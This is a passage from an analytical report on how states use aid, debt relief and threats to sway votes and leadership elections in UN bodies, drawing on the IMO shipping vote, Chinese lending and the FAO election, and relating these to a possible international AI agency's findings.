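A state can punish governments for their votes only if it knows how each one voted, which secret ballots would hide. The United States has tracked how governments vote at the UN since the 1980s, and by law the State Department must identify the votes it considers important in its yearly report to Congress on UN voting. A provision passed in 1983 also barred some aid to any country that the president found to be consistently opposing American foreign policy. Because the ban required a presidential finding, the White House could spare useful governments.

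There is little evidence that opponents lose aid. Dreher, Lang and colleagues found that Security Council dissenters missed out on extra American aid, but their aid did not, on average, fall below its usual level. Kuziemko and Werker describe earlier studies of aid and General Assembly votes as mixed, and as doing little to show whether aid affected votes or votes affected aid. Yemen therefore looks like an exception. But an average can hide a few severe punishments, and those may be enough to worry other countries.

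### The shipping vote

The American threats over shipping in 2025 were much more successful. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. Its proposed Net-Zero Framework would have limited the greenhouse gases a ship could emit per unit of energy, and charged ships that missed the targets $100 or $380 a tonne, depending on how far they fell short. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* cites an estimate that the charges would raise $11–12 billion a year between 2028 and 2030, for cleaner ships and for developing countries. Members were voting on a rule rather than a disputed fact, so the case is only indirectly relevant to contested findings.

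In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Approval took a simple majority, according to shipping researchers at University College London (UCL, 2025). Adoption, due in October, needed two-thirds, according to *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. The April votes would have been enough, since 80% of the 79 votes for or against were in favor.

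*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, notes that many states with strong views had abstained and calls that support "less than impressive". The United States had not attended the April meeting.

The American campaign began in August, when three cabinet secretaries warned that countries backing the framework "should be on notice". On 10 October the administration listed possible punishments in a single statement that reached every government with a vote. Shakil and Baertlein (2025) report in *US Threatens States that Back IMO Net-Zero Framework* that these included closing American ports to a country's ships, restricting visas, charging fees and imposing sanctions on individual officials.

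The private threats were more personal. For *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine diplomats involved in the talks. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors could not go ashore at American ports if he voted yes. A Jamaican negotiator was reportedly told he could never visit the United States again. The diplomats also described tariff threats. European officials gave similar accounts in *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025), including threats to the visas of negotiators' relatives.

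The administration denied threatening or intimidating diplomats personally, and the people who described those threats were anonymous. But the administration had published its general threats, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. If the personal threats occurred, they resemble the coercion of representatives described in Article 51 of the Vienna Convention, though that article does not cover a vote to postpone a meeting.

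On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then called for a vote on Singapore's suggestion to adjourn for a year. The IMO's lawyers ruled that a procedural motion comes before a substantive one, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the environmental group Seas At Risk. Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn, with 21 abstentions, and never voted on the framework.

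### Which governments moved, and why

Knowler (2026) counts 34 countries that changed position between April and October and supported the delay. Others that had voted for the framework in April abstained, and a few moved the other way.

| State | April 2025 | October 2025 | Evidence about its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | For the framework | For delay | Had reaffirmed its support shortly before the vote |
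| India, Kenya | For the framework | For delay | Faced the general American threats; own reasons unclear |
| Panama | For the framework | For delay | Registers many ships, which a port ban would have hit |
| Greece, Cyprus | For the framework | Abstained | Own large fleets; several big Greek shipping firms had changed their position |
| Japan | For the framework | Abstained | Owns a large fleet and proposed its own alternative in 2026 |
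| Argentina | Abstained | Against the framework | Proposed a version without a carbon price in 2026 |
| Vanuatu | Abstained | For the framework | Thought it too weak, but better than nothing |

S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) and Dialogue Earth identify most of these changes. The *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, by the ship design firm Herbert, also lists the Philippines, Liberia, South Korea, Thailand and several others among the former supporters that backed the delay or abstained.

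The argument that the threats were the main cause of the reversal rests on timing. The United States stayed away in April and campaigned hard before October, and a majority of 47 votes turned into a defeat. In India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, the UCL researchers at first took the changed positions as evidence that the threats had worked. After another week of talks, they were more cautious. In India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*, they called American and Saudi pressure "central" but said the full explanation is hard to break down.

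Many governments had other reasons to hesitate. In April they were only approving a draft for circulation, but in October they faced a binding rule, and several delegations cited its unfinished guidelines as a reason for their vote. Dominica's ambassador feared that higher shipping costs would raise prices on an island that imports much of what it uses. UCL's Tristan Smith called such worries "very legitimate", and his group had estimated that the cost of transporting goods would rise by about 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035.

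China's change is particularly hard to attribute to the published threats. Visa limits and port fees matter less to China than to a Caribbean island, and China was in a trade dispute with Washington at the time and may have had other things to bargain over. The diplomats said that the harshest language went to small and poor countries. Threats against those countries were also the most believable, since closing American ports to every ship from China, Japan and Europe would have seriously damaged American trade.

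Events the following spring provide only modest evidence. When the committee met in April 2026, 59 states accepted the framework as the basis for further work, according to UCL's account in World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. They included five that had voted for the delay and ten that had abstained or taken no position. Seatrade Maritime's *Is the tide turning against US opposition to the IMO NZF?* quotes an industry source as saying that delegates were not turning up to meetings with the Americans.

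Only five of the 57 had returned by April, which is weak evidence that fear of punishment was not the sole cause of the October result. Washington had not withdrawn its threats, and another 14 of the 57 took no position in April, as a frightened government might do. The threats probably decided the October vote, because four switches from delay to continuing would have reversed it, but they are much less likely to account for all 34 changes.

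### A second delay without a vote

The IMO met again in late November and early December 2026. This time an American official, Federal Maritime Commission chair Laura DiBella, said on the record that she had warned the states with the largest ship registries that backing the original plan could cost them "billions of dollars", according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026).

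These states were also worth pressing because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing afterwards, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) explains. A few governments with big registries could therefore block a measure that would otherwise take dozens of votes to defeat.

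Members agreed a three-page outline and put off the decision until 2027 instead of reopening the adoption session on 4 December. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work harder. In a body that tries to avoid narrow majorities, an opponent without a blocking coalition may still be able to stop a vote by convincing the organisers that it would be divisive.

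The delay also changed what members will vote on. Dominguez said the April 2027 talks would focus on a new text instead of the approved framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that this text drops the two levels of target, at least at first, and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Ships would not have to comply until 2030, two years later than planned.

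### Why opponents preferred to postpone

Opponents of the framework needed more votes to adjourn than to defeat it. With 106 votes cast, adjournment needed 54. Adoption needed two-thirds, which would have been 71 if the same 106 governments had voted, so 36 no votes would have defeated the framework. Herbert's brief says the opposition was approaching that third but the result was uncertain. The opponents found 57 votes for delay when they could not be sure of 36 against the framework, which suggests that at least 20 governments would vote to postpone a measure they were unwilling to reject.

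A government that votes to adjourn gives up less, because it can tell Washington that it helped and tell its own public that it still supports the measure. India gave a similar explanation at the IAEA when it said that its vote on Iran had bought time. Some supporters may also have welcomed the adjournment, since a defeat would have been harder to undo. According to The Maritime Executive, there was a strong possibility that the framework would have lost.

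A procedural motion also lets the blocking side choose what governments vote on. Because the adjournment came first, governments that wanted to vote for the framework never got the chance. Brazil's delegate had warned that a delay would amount to "rejection", because the dates in the text would have to be renegotiated. He was largely right, even though a majority supported the framework again six months later.

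A leading AI state facing a threshold finding could combine the two methods, threatening to withdraw chip licences and asking only for a few more months of testing. On a board like the IAEA's, where a simple majority decides both questions, it would need about as many votes to postpone a finding as to defeat it, but each vote to postpone would probably be easier to get. By the time the board met again, the developer might have replaced the system with a newer one, in which case inspectors would have to restart their tests.

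## Chinese development finance and votes at the United Nations

A state that lends to dozens of countries year after year may not need to pay for individual votes, because a government that hopes for another loan, or is struggling to repay the last one, has a reason to avoid offending its lender on any question. China is the obvious case to study. Lang and Steinert (2025) describe it in *The Illiberal Challenge to the Liberal International Order* as the world's largest bilateral aid donor and the country to which poorer countries' governments owe the most.

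China has also reportedly made more specific offers, such as debt relief for Cameroon before the 2019 election of the head of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. But most of its finance has no known condition about a vote, so it is not vote buying as defined here. It may still make governments more likely to vote with China, which would then need to buy fewer votes.

### Measuring voting alignment

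Researchers usually measure a country's closeness to China by its votes in the UN General Assembly, where every member state votes on dozens of resolutions a year. Few of these votes have practical consequences, so they are a doubtful guide to what a government would do under pressure. But Strüver (2012) argues in *What Friends Are Made Of* that because the votes are largely symbolic, they vary more than decisions such as the choice of allies, and so contain more information about what governments want.

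The simplest measure of voting alignment is an agreement score, the share of votes on which two states vote the same way. Researchers often count an abstention as half an agreement with a yes or a no. Two states can score highly without having much in common, because most resolutions pass by large majorities. Suppose two governments each vote yes on 90% of resolutions and no on the rest. Even if each voted at random, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, a score corrected for chance is

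(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17,

where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Strüver uses a more elaborate score of this kind.

Agreement scores can change with the agenda, even when they are corrected for chance. Suppose China and another country agree on every resolution about development and disagree on every resolution about nuclear weapons. In a year with 60 development resolutions and 20 nuclear ones, they agree 75% of the time. In a year with 40 of each, they agree 50% of the time, although neither has changed its position. Scores like these suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union voted more alike during parts of the Cold War than the two sides did after it, according to *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe*.

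Many researchers therefore use ideal points, which place every state on a single line according to how it votes. In a simple version, the probability that state i votes yes on resolution j is

P = Φ(bⱼθᵢ − aⱼ),

where θᵢ is the state's ideal point, aⱼ is how hard the resolution is to support, bⱼ is how sharply it divides the two ends of the line, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the result into a probability. A resolution that everybody supports has a bⱼ near zero and hardly affects the estimates. When the Assembly votes on nearly the same text in another year, researchers hold aⱼ and bⱼ fixed, so that a changed vote appears as a change in the state's position.

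Only the repeated resolutions link the scores from one year to the next, so many new resolutions can still shift them. In data from the Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation* (2025), where a higher score means a position closer to that of the United States, Austria moved from −0.31 in 2021 to 0.14 in 2023, and Argentina from −0.89 to −0.46. During that period, the Assembly voted on several resolutions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It is hard to tell how much of each shift came from a change in the government's views and how much from the new resolutions.

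Placing states on a single line also hides how their votes differ by subject. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* suggests that researchers interested in human rights or arms control might do better with estimates made for those subjects. There is no voting record on AI capability thresholds, so a state's general closeness to China or the United States would be at best a rough guide to its vote on a threshold finding.

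### Trade, grants and loans

Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) studied China's trade with Africa and Latin America from 1992 to 2006 and found that countries that traded more with China were more likely to move towards its positions at the UN. They focused on human rights votes, where China has consistently opposed resolutions that single out a country. Because China's position was stable, they could attribute growing agreement to a change in the other country's position.

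In a 2016 journal article, Strüver tested a wider range of explanations for why some UN member states were in the quarter that voted most like China from 1990 to 2008. Each step closer to China on a seven-step scale of similarity in political rights and civil liberties raised a country's odds of being in that group by about 50%. Each additional Chinese aid project a year raised the odds by about 45%, but this effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Strüver included trade, arms and diplomatic ties in the same model.

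Dependence on imports from China predicted political agreement with China better than dependence on exports did. This does not fit the usual account of economic pressure very well, since a government that feared losing the Chinese market should care mainly about its exports. Trade also predicted which countries would stay close to China, while aid and arms deliveries predicted which would become close. Strüver takes this as a sign that close trade partly results from political agreement, and he stresses that he has not established that any of these ties causes agreement.

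The link between UN votes and Chinese finance also depends on the type of finance. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2,043 Chinese projects in Africa from 2000 to 2012, separating aid on generous terms from commercial finance such as export credits and loans near market rates. A country whose agreement score with China was 0.1 higher, on a scale from zero to one, received 51% more in grants the following year. Commercial finance went to oil producers, countries that traded more with China and countries with less debt, regardless of how they voted. Since grants made up only about a tenth of the money and loans 86%, China seems to have allocated most of it without much regard to UN votes.

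China's commercial loans may still influence how recipients vote afterwards. Räss, Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached*, found that democracies moved strongly towards China's positions in response to commercially oriented finance, while autocracies did not. Perhaps the autocracies already agreed with China and had less room to move. The shift among democracies is better evidence of influence than a link between votes and grants, because a loan made for commercial reasons is less likely to be a reward for earlier votes.

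*Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment* reports that Chinese lending to African governments from 2000 to 2020 slightly reduced their agreement with China. To remove the effect of existing friendships, the study uses only the part of lending that a country's stock of Chinese debt predicts. But that debt comes from earlier loans, which may also have depended on friendship, so the method probably does not remove the effect.

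Two further studies suggest that the prospect of new money influences votes more than money already received. Lang and Steinert compiled more than 1,500 resolutions of the UN Human Rights Council, of which 485 went to a vote, and analysed the votes up to 2020. Countries that received aid or a financial bailout from China were more likely to vote with China on resolutions that weakened individual rights. Joining the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure programme, made no such difference, and neither did official visits or Chinese cultural institutes. *Shifting political influence*, which covers 1990 to 2020, found that countries with large debts to China moved away from its positions during debt crises. Western lenders are often the main source of help in these crises, because Chinese bailouts tend to carry high interest and leave the debt in place.

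### Lending to governments that already agree

China may finance countries because they already vote with it, or, as with American aid, a change of government may both move a country's votes closer to China's and bring it more money. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues used votes to predict grants, while most of the other studies used finance to predict votes. Friendly relations with China could produce either result by causing both the votes and the finance.

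China's dispute with Taiwan makes it harder still to tell whether Chinese money changes votes, because China usually refuses aid to countries that recognise the government in Taipei. Chad received no Chinese official finance from 2000 to 2005, and got its first funds only after it restored relations with Beijing in August 2006. If Chad then voted more often with China, the cause could have been the money or the new relationship. The Journalist's Resource cites Costa Rica, which got a $100 million football stadium, as an example of how China rewards its trading partners, but Costa Rica had also switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 2007.

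The condition on Taiwan shows that China can tie finance to a diplomatic decision and enforce the condition for years. But recognition is a single public act, which is much easier to monitor than a government's votes across dozens of resolutions.

The best studies look for changes in economic ties that a country's politics did not cause. *International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2021) uses China's arrival in the world economy and the falling cost of air travel, both of which changed how much countries depended on each trading partner. As a country became more dependent on a partner, it moved politically towards that partner. This is fairly strong evidence that trade affects alignment, but trade can do this without any payment or threat. For example, companies that sell to China may press their own government to stay on good terms with it.

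*Strategies of a Rising Power* examines aid to the governments that held the rotating chairs of the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. In the years when a government held the chair, Chinese government agencies committed seven times more to it, an increase of $90 million for the average project. Chinese banks showed no such pattern. A government cannot easily time its turn in the chair to match a warmer relationship with Beijing, so China probably wanted something from the chairs, though the increase alone does not show that it got anything in return.

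The same study found no link between Chinese finance and a seat on the Security Council, but it did find that China gave African members of the Council far less in grants than it gave other African countries. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues interpret this as punishment for siding with the West. They did not look at how those members had voted on the Council, so this is only one possible explanation.

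The evidence on American aid is stronger than the evidence on Chinese finance because it links extra money to when countries sit on the Security Council and how they vote there. Researchers have found no comparable pattern for Chinese finance. Most have had to rely on General Assembly votes, and similar findings exist for Western aid. For example, Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, found that among 93 developing countries, those that voted more often with the United States received larger aid commitments from Western donors.

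Some of the difference may come from the data. China does not systematically publish records of its projects, so researchers compile them from news reports and other public sources. In the African data, 41% of projects had no recorded value. Secret payments for votes could easily be missing. Most of the studies also end by 2020, and China has since reduced its lending to developing countries, according to EBA (2026), the Swedish government's expert group on aid.

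### The vote on Xinjiang

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 members, which the General Assembly elects for three-year terms. On 31 August 2022 the UN's human rights office published an assessment of China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The office concluded that the abuses might amount to crimes against humanity. On 26 September the United States submitted a draft decision asking the Council only to debate the report, according to Radio Free Asia's *Call for debate on rights violations in Xinjiang rejected* (2022).

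China lobbied intensely against a proposal for the UN Human Rights Council to hold a debate on Xinjiang, according to GMA Network's *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate* (2022). The Council rejected the proposal on 6 October 2022 by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022) reports that it was only the second motion to fail in the Council's 16 years.

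The Council never ruled on whether the abuses had occurred, because members voted only on the agenda. A government could vote no without disputing anything in the report, as it could in a vote to adjourn. A leading AI state might try to stop a threshold finding in the same way, by asking members to keep the technical report off the agenda.

Hendrix and Noland (2023), in *The West Versus Beijing*, compared 14 possible explanations for how members voted. They estimated a model for each of the 16,384 possible combinations of these explanations, giving more weight to the models that the data supported better. The table lists some of the explanations and roughly how likely each is to belong in a good account of the vote.

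| Possible explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Arms deliveries from China, 2012–2022 | 99% |
| How democratic the country is | 91% |
| NATO membership | 56% |
| Share of exports that go to China | 37% |
| Belt and Road membership | 29% |
| The government's own record on torture and killings | 9% |
| Muslim majority or membership of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | 9% |
| Discrimination against minorities or a separatist conflict at home | 8% |
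| Debt to China | 8% |

All ten NATO members voted to hold the debate. Of the 16 countries that had received Chinese arms, 13 voted no and three abstained. Those 13 were most of the 18 countries that joined China in voting no. Arms sales create a lasting dependence, since the buyer needs spare parts and ammunition. But China may also prefer to sell arms to governments it already trusts, and Hendrix and Noland knew of no explicit deal over the vote.

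The low figures for debt and the Belt and Road do not rule out financial influence. The debt data were five years old by the time of the vote. About 72% of the Council's members had joined the Belt and Road, so membership did little to distinguish the two sides. Hendrix and Noland also did not test aid or bailouts, the two kinds of finance that predicted votes in Lang and Steinert's much larger sample.

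Many governments object on principle to resolutions that single out one country. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, 34 Asian states rejected the use of human rights "as an instrument of political pressure". Governments with poor human rights records also have a selfish reason to object, but Hendrix and Noland found that a government's record did little to explain its vote on Xinjiang once they controlled for how democratic the government was. Religious solidarity also did little to help the Uyghurs. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all voted against the debate.

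The next day, the same 47 members approved an independent expert to monitor human rights in Russia, by 17 votes to 6 with 24 abstentions. Of the 19 governments that had voted against a debate on Xinjiang, 13 abstained. Their choice to oppose the Xinjiang debate but only abstain on Russia suggests that a general objection to singling out countries does not fully explain their support for China. The two cases are not fully comparable, however, because Russia had invaded a neighbour and had fewer allies.

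Influencing three governments would have been enough to block the debate, which would have gone ahead by 17 votes to 16 if three of the 18 governments that voted with China had abstained instead. A statistical analysis of 46 countries could easily fail to detect three governments that changed their votes because of a loan. The sponsors had to settle for a joint statement by 50 countries at the General Assembly on 31 October, which needed no vote.

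## Debt relief and other inducements in elections of agency heads

A government that expects several unwelcome findings may do better to influence who runs the agency than to pay for votes on each one. The head appoints staff, decides when a report is ready and approves its wording. The IAEA Board's 2025 finding on Iran, for example, followed the director general's conclusions. If he had called the evidence inconclusive, undecided governments could easily have abstained without payment.

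A head also serves for years, so electing a friendly one can be worth more to a payer than buying a coalition to block a single finding. Suppose the agency will consider n findings during the head's term, a coalition to block each one costs V, and a friendly head has a probability s of keeping each from coming to a vote. Electing that head then saves the payer about n × s × V. With four findings, a 30% chance of stopping each and a cost of $100 million per coalition, the saving is about $120 million, even though the head would probably fail to stop most of the findings.

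### The 2019 election at the Food and Agriculture Organization

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is the UN agency for farming and food security. Its 194 members choose the director-general by secret ballot, with one vote each. If nobody wins a majority, the last-placed candidate drops out and members vote again (Chatham House 2019). Cameroon, China, France, Georgia and India each put forward a candidate for the 2019 election. China's candidate was Qu Dongyu, a vice minister of agriculture.

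In January 2019 a senior Chinese diplomat, Yang Jiechi, visited Cameroon and wrote off some of its debt. Neither government announced this. According to CNN (2019), China's foreign ministry confirmed the waiver, worth $78.4 million, only after a Chinese news report had put it at $5.2 billion. On 21 March Cameroon's candidate, Médi Moungui, withdrew. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *In the room* (2021) cites this as an example of China using economic leverage to win support for its candidates. The committee relied on a magazine report by Lynch and Gramer (2019), *Outfoxed and Outgunned*, so it does not independently confirm the link.

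China had a reason to waive the debt that was unrelated to the FAO. Beijing Review's *Tangible Results* reports that in September 2018 President Xi Jinping promised to cancel interest-free government loans due by the end of that year for Africa's poorest and most indebted countries. The foreign ministry described the Cameroonian debt in almost the same terms. China had also cancelled $30 million to $34 million of Cameroon's debt on each of three earlier occasions. In CNN's article, published before Moungui withdrew, analysts attributed the waiver to China's interest in Cameroon's ports and did not mention the FAO.

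The dates don't fit a simple exchange very well either, because a buyer would normally want the withdrawal before granting the waiver. The African Union's *Decision on African Candidatures* endorsed Moungui in February, after the waiver, and FAO (2019) still listed him as a candidate on 4 March.

On the other hand, the waiver was more than twice as large as any of the three earlier ones, and Moungui withdrew despite having the African Union's support. In his letter, published in FAO's *Appointment of the Director-General* (2019), he cited personal considerations arising from Cameroon's higher interests in its bilateral and multilateral relations. That sounds like a government protecting its relationship with another government, though he did not say which one. China would probably have cancelled the debt anyway, but it could still have used the occasion to ask for a favour or hint at further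 relief. Cameroon owed China about a third of its $10 billion debt, which left room for more relief.

Other claims about the campaign come mainly from Lee's (2020) testimony to a US commission on China, *The United Nations*, and from Devex's *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns*.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China threatened to block exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay | Lee reports the threats and says all three reportedly backed Qu | Alleged |
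| China used Belt and Road investments to win votes | An editorial in the journal *Nature* cited reports of this | Alleged |
| Qu might seek Beijing's approval for his decisions | The United States raised this with him in April | Qu rejected it, calling himself a professional scientist |
| The United States set out to defeat Qu | An American paper for FAO members gave this as its "primary objective" | Documented |

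The Chinese side hardly engaged with the claim about Cameroon. Gong (2019) answered Lynch and Gramer in *The world deserves a Chinese FAO director-general*, an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN. The piece credited Qu's victory to China's success against hunger and poverty and did not mention the debt.

On 23 June Qu won in the first round with 108 of 191 votes. France's candidate, Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle, received 71, and the American-backed Georgian, Davit Kirvalidze, received 12. There would have been a second round if 13 of Qu's supporters had voted for other candidates, or if 25 had abstained. If inducements decided the first round, they would have had to sway at least 13 governments, and the published allegations name only four.

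The withdrawals may have mattered more than any purchase of individual votes. India's candidate also withdrew on 13 June, without a public explanation. That left Qu as the only candidate from the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, which endorsed him four days later (Lin, 2019, *G77 & China Plenary members reached a consensus*). Lee puts the G77 at 70% of UN members, or about 135 states. The endorsement alone could have given Qu more votes than he received.

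Paying a rival to withdraw is not vote buying as defined here, because the payment does not depend on how anyone votes. It can be much cheaper than buying votes, since removing one candidate may free dozens of votes at once. A withdrawal is also public, so the payer can see that it got what it paid for.

A secret ballot makes votes harder to check, and FAO members have argued about whether delegates may photograph their ballot papers. A photograph would let a government prove to a payer how its delegate had voted. Western members wanted stricter secrecy, while China and others defended a sovereign right to take pictures, according to The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN* (2022). For the 2023 election, FAO asked delegates to hand over their phones before voting, according to its *Secret ballot vote for the election of the Director-General* (2023). Some governments reveal their votes themselves.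 Italy told both France and China in advance that it would support the French candidate, according to ANSA's *Italy voted for French candidate* (2019).

### The 2020 election at the patent agency

China lost the next big contest in March 2020, when the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, chose a Singaporean as its head over China's candidate. A British minister told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Britain had led the effort to elect him, and the committee adds that the United States and other allies also worked for him. The committee does not suggest that they paid for votes, but it does not say what anyone offered in private.

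In 2019 the European Union and the United States supported different candidates at the FAO, and members were told in the American paper to vote for whichever was better placed in each round. Western governments learned from that election and agreed on one candidate, from a country outside their own group, for the 2020 WIPO race. A single candidate at the FAO would still have needed some of Qu's supporters, because the two Western-backed candidates got only 83 votes between them, 13 short of a majority. African governments also had an alternative to China's candidate early in the WIPO race, when the African Union approved Ghana's Edward Kwakwa.

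The two elections suggest that a wealthy sponsor cannot count on getting its candidate elected, particularly once its rivals treat the contest as important. They provide little evidence about whether money wins votes, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows what China offered in either case.

Around the time of the WIPO contest, Godement (2020) doubted that a state needs the top post to spy on an agency. If that is right, the post is valuable mainly for control over staff, priorities and reports. Lee says China used its leadership of the International Telecommunication Union to promote the equipment maker Huawei. The Loop's *How China is reshaping UN development work* credits Qu with making the FAO more agile, but also reports criticism that he echoed Russian rhetoric on Ukraine and evaded UN accountability structures. None of this involved altering a technical report to suit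 a government, which is what a state facing a contested finding would want.

### Aid to the governments that fill the seats

A state can also try to influence who sits on the body that votes. Most research on money and Security Council seats looks at the aid countries receive after winning one. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, asks instead whether countries that give more aid are more likely to be elected. Using data from 1960 to 2022, Uzonyi estimates a donor's chance of winning a seat in a given year from the aid it gave the year before, controlling for its income, population, level of democracy and time since its last election.

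Larger donors won more often, but the effect was modest. On average, donors in the data won a seat in 5.4% of the years studied. Uzonyi's coefficient implies that a donor starting from that average would raise its chance to about 6.3% by doubling its aid, and to about 9% by giving ten times as much. A country is unlikely to increase its whole aid budget tenfold for that gain, though aid aimed at the right voters might achieve more.

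Uzonyi suggests that aid works in two ways, by building a reputation as a good international citizen and by winning the gratitude of recipients. Only the second resembles buying votes. In contested elections, the candidate that gave more aid within its own regional group was more likely to win, while in unopposed elections such aid made no significant difference. This fits the idea that donors ask for favours in return when they need them, but unopposed candidates nearly always win, so aid could not have helped them much. The data also cover only about 18 countries a year, nearly all established donors. Generous donors may also win because they have better diplomats.

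Turkey's 2008 campaign for a UN Security Council seat shows more clearly how the bargaining can go. Turkish aid rose rapidly from 2003, when the government began preparing its bid, and Turkey won in the first round with 151 of 192 votes. Officials from Iceland, which lost, later told researchers that several governments had named exactly what Turkey had given them and asked whether Iceland could match it. Iceland had an obvious reason to blame its loss on Turkey's money, and its own promises were hard to believe because its banks had just failed. Still, these governments were apparently not ashamed to ask for a better offer.

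The draft paper *Does African Aid Buy UN Security Council Seats?* (Anyiam-Osigwe, 2025) looks at loans from a fund that Nigeria set up at the African Development Bank in 1976. Nigeria needs its West African neighbours' backing to become the region's candidate for the Security Council, and its finance ministry can approve or reject each loan. Over the whole period to 2019, the neighbours received a loan in 9% of the years they were eligible, and other eligible countries in 8%. While Nigeria sat on the Council, the figures were 13% and 6%.

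The draft's coefficients imply that the neighbours' odds of a loan during Nigeria's terms were about 2.3 times those of other countries. The draft gives this figure as 2.81, which instead measures how much the gap widened compared with other years. The result is significant only at the 10% level. The fund existed during just four of Nigeria's terms, so the 13% probably represents no more than 10 to 15 loans.

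The loans also came after the election, so they look more like rewards than advance payments, unless Nigeria had promised them beforehand. Staff at the bank told Anyiam-Osigwe that Nigeria rarely used the fund for its own ends. A former Nigerian official said that borrowers are often the first to propose a loan, which suggests that neighbours may ask for one once Nigeria owes them something.

These are countries campaigning for their own seats. A leading AI state with a secure seat on an AI board would instead want to fill the elected seats with friendly countries, which may be harder. Uzonyi notes that earlier researchers expected countries dependent on aid from the Council's permanent members to win seats more often, but found little evidence of this.

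### Choosing the head and experts of an AI agency

Suppose an AI agency copied the IAEA's rule that its head needs two-thirds of the votes on a 35-member board. If everyone voted, a state would need 24 votes to install its own candidate but only 12 to block one known for strict testing, compared with 18 to defeat a finding. It could keep blocking candidates until the board settled on somebody cautious. Governments could easily justify such votes, because there are always respectable reasons to prefer one candidate to another.

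Influencing the experts may cost even less. Many of the people able to test advanced AI systems would probably come from the companies that build them, and the leading AI state could offer to lend the agency staff for free. It could also pay for particular tests. The Foreign Affairs Committee warns that UN agencies short of basic funding rely on voluntary contributions reserved for programmes the donors choose, which gives donors considerable influence over the agencies' work. An AI state could fund the tests its systems were likely to pass, leaving the agency without money for the others, so the board might never receive a report that it needed to vote on.

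A head who owes the job to one government may still disappoint it, because no one can enforce a promise about future reports. Other states could also run their own tests, and staff could leak results the head left out. The sponsor keeps more influence if the head wants a second term. Qu won a second term in 2023 with 168 of 182 votes and no opponent, according to Welthungerhilfe's *The United Nations and China's Rise*.

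An AI state that helped choose an agency's head might not benefit until a finding came up several years later, and by then an outsider would find it hard to connect the result to a payment.

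## Aid, new members and the ban on commercial whaling

The member governments of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set binding limits on whaling by vote. In 1982 they voted to halt commercial whaling. The halt is still in force, despite decades of argument about the science and a long campaign by Japan to recruit enough members to lift it. The governments voted on catch limits, not on a formal finding of fact, but they had to settle questions that would also arise under an AI agreement, such as how strong the evidence for a halt must be and how many votes it should take to end one.

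### A temporary halt with no end date

Each IWC member has one vote under the commission's founding treaty, the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting. Changes to the Schedule, the binding list of catch limits and other whaling rules, need a three-quarters majority and must be based on "scientific findings".

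The ban, usually called the moratorium, is paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *Schedule* (2018). It set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter", and required the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. The Commission could consider other limits without adopting any, so the limits stay at zero until three-quarters of the members voting choose different ones.

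In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, Morishita (2013) argues that the governments meant the halt to be temporary. He negotiated for Japan for many years, so he is hardly neutral, but the meeting records he quotes support him on this point. In 1974 the American delegate asked for a ten-year pause because the data on whale stocks were uncertain. In 1981 Britain said it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban".

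Since then the evidence has improved for some species but not for others. According to the Commission's own summary, cited by Morishita, only two species of large whale were in danger of extinction, and there were several hundred thousand Antarctic minke whales. Antarctic blue whales were still scarce. But in 1994 the members also banned commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there, so better data alone could no longer settle the dispute.

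Under the three-quarters rule, a proposal passes only if it gets at least three yes votes for every no. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. Two more governments voting no would have defeated it even if all 25 supporters had still voted yes, because nine no votes would have required 27 in favour.

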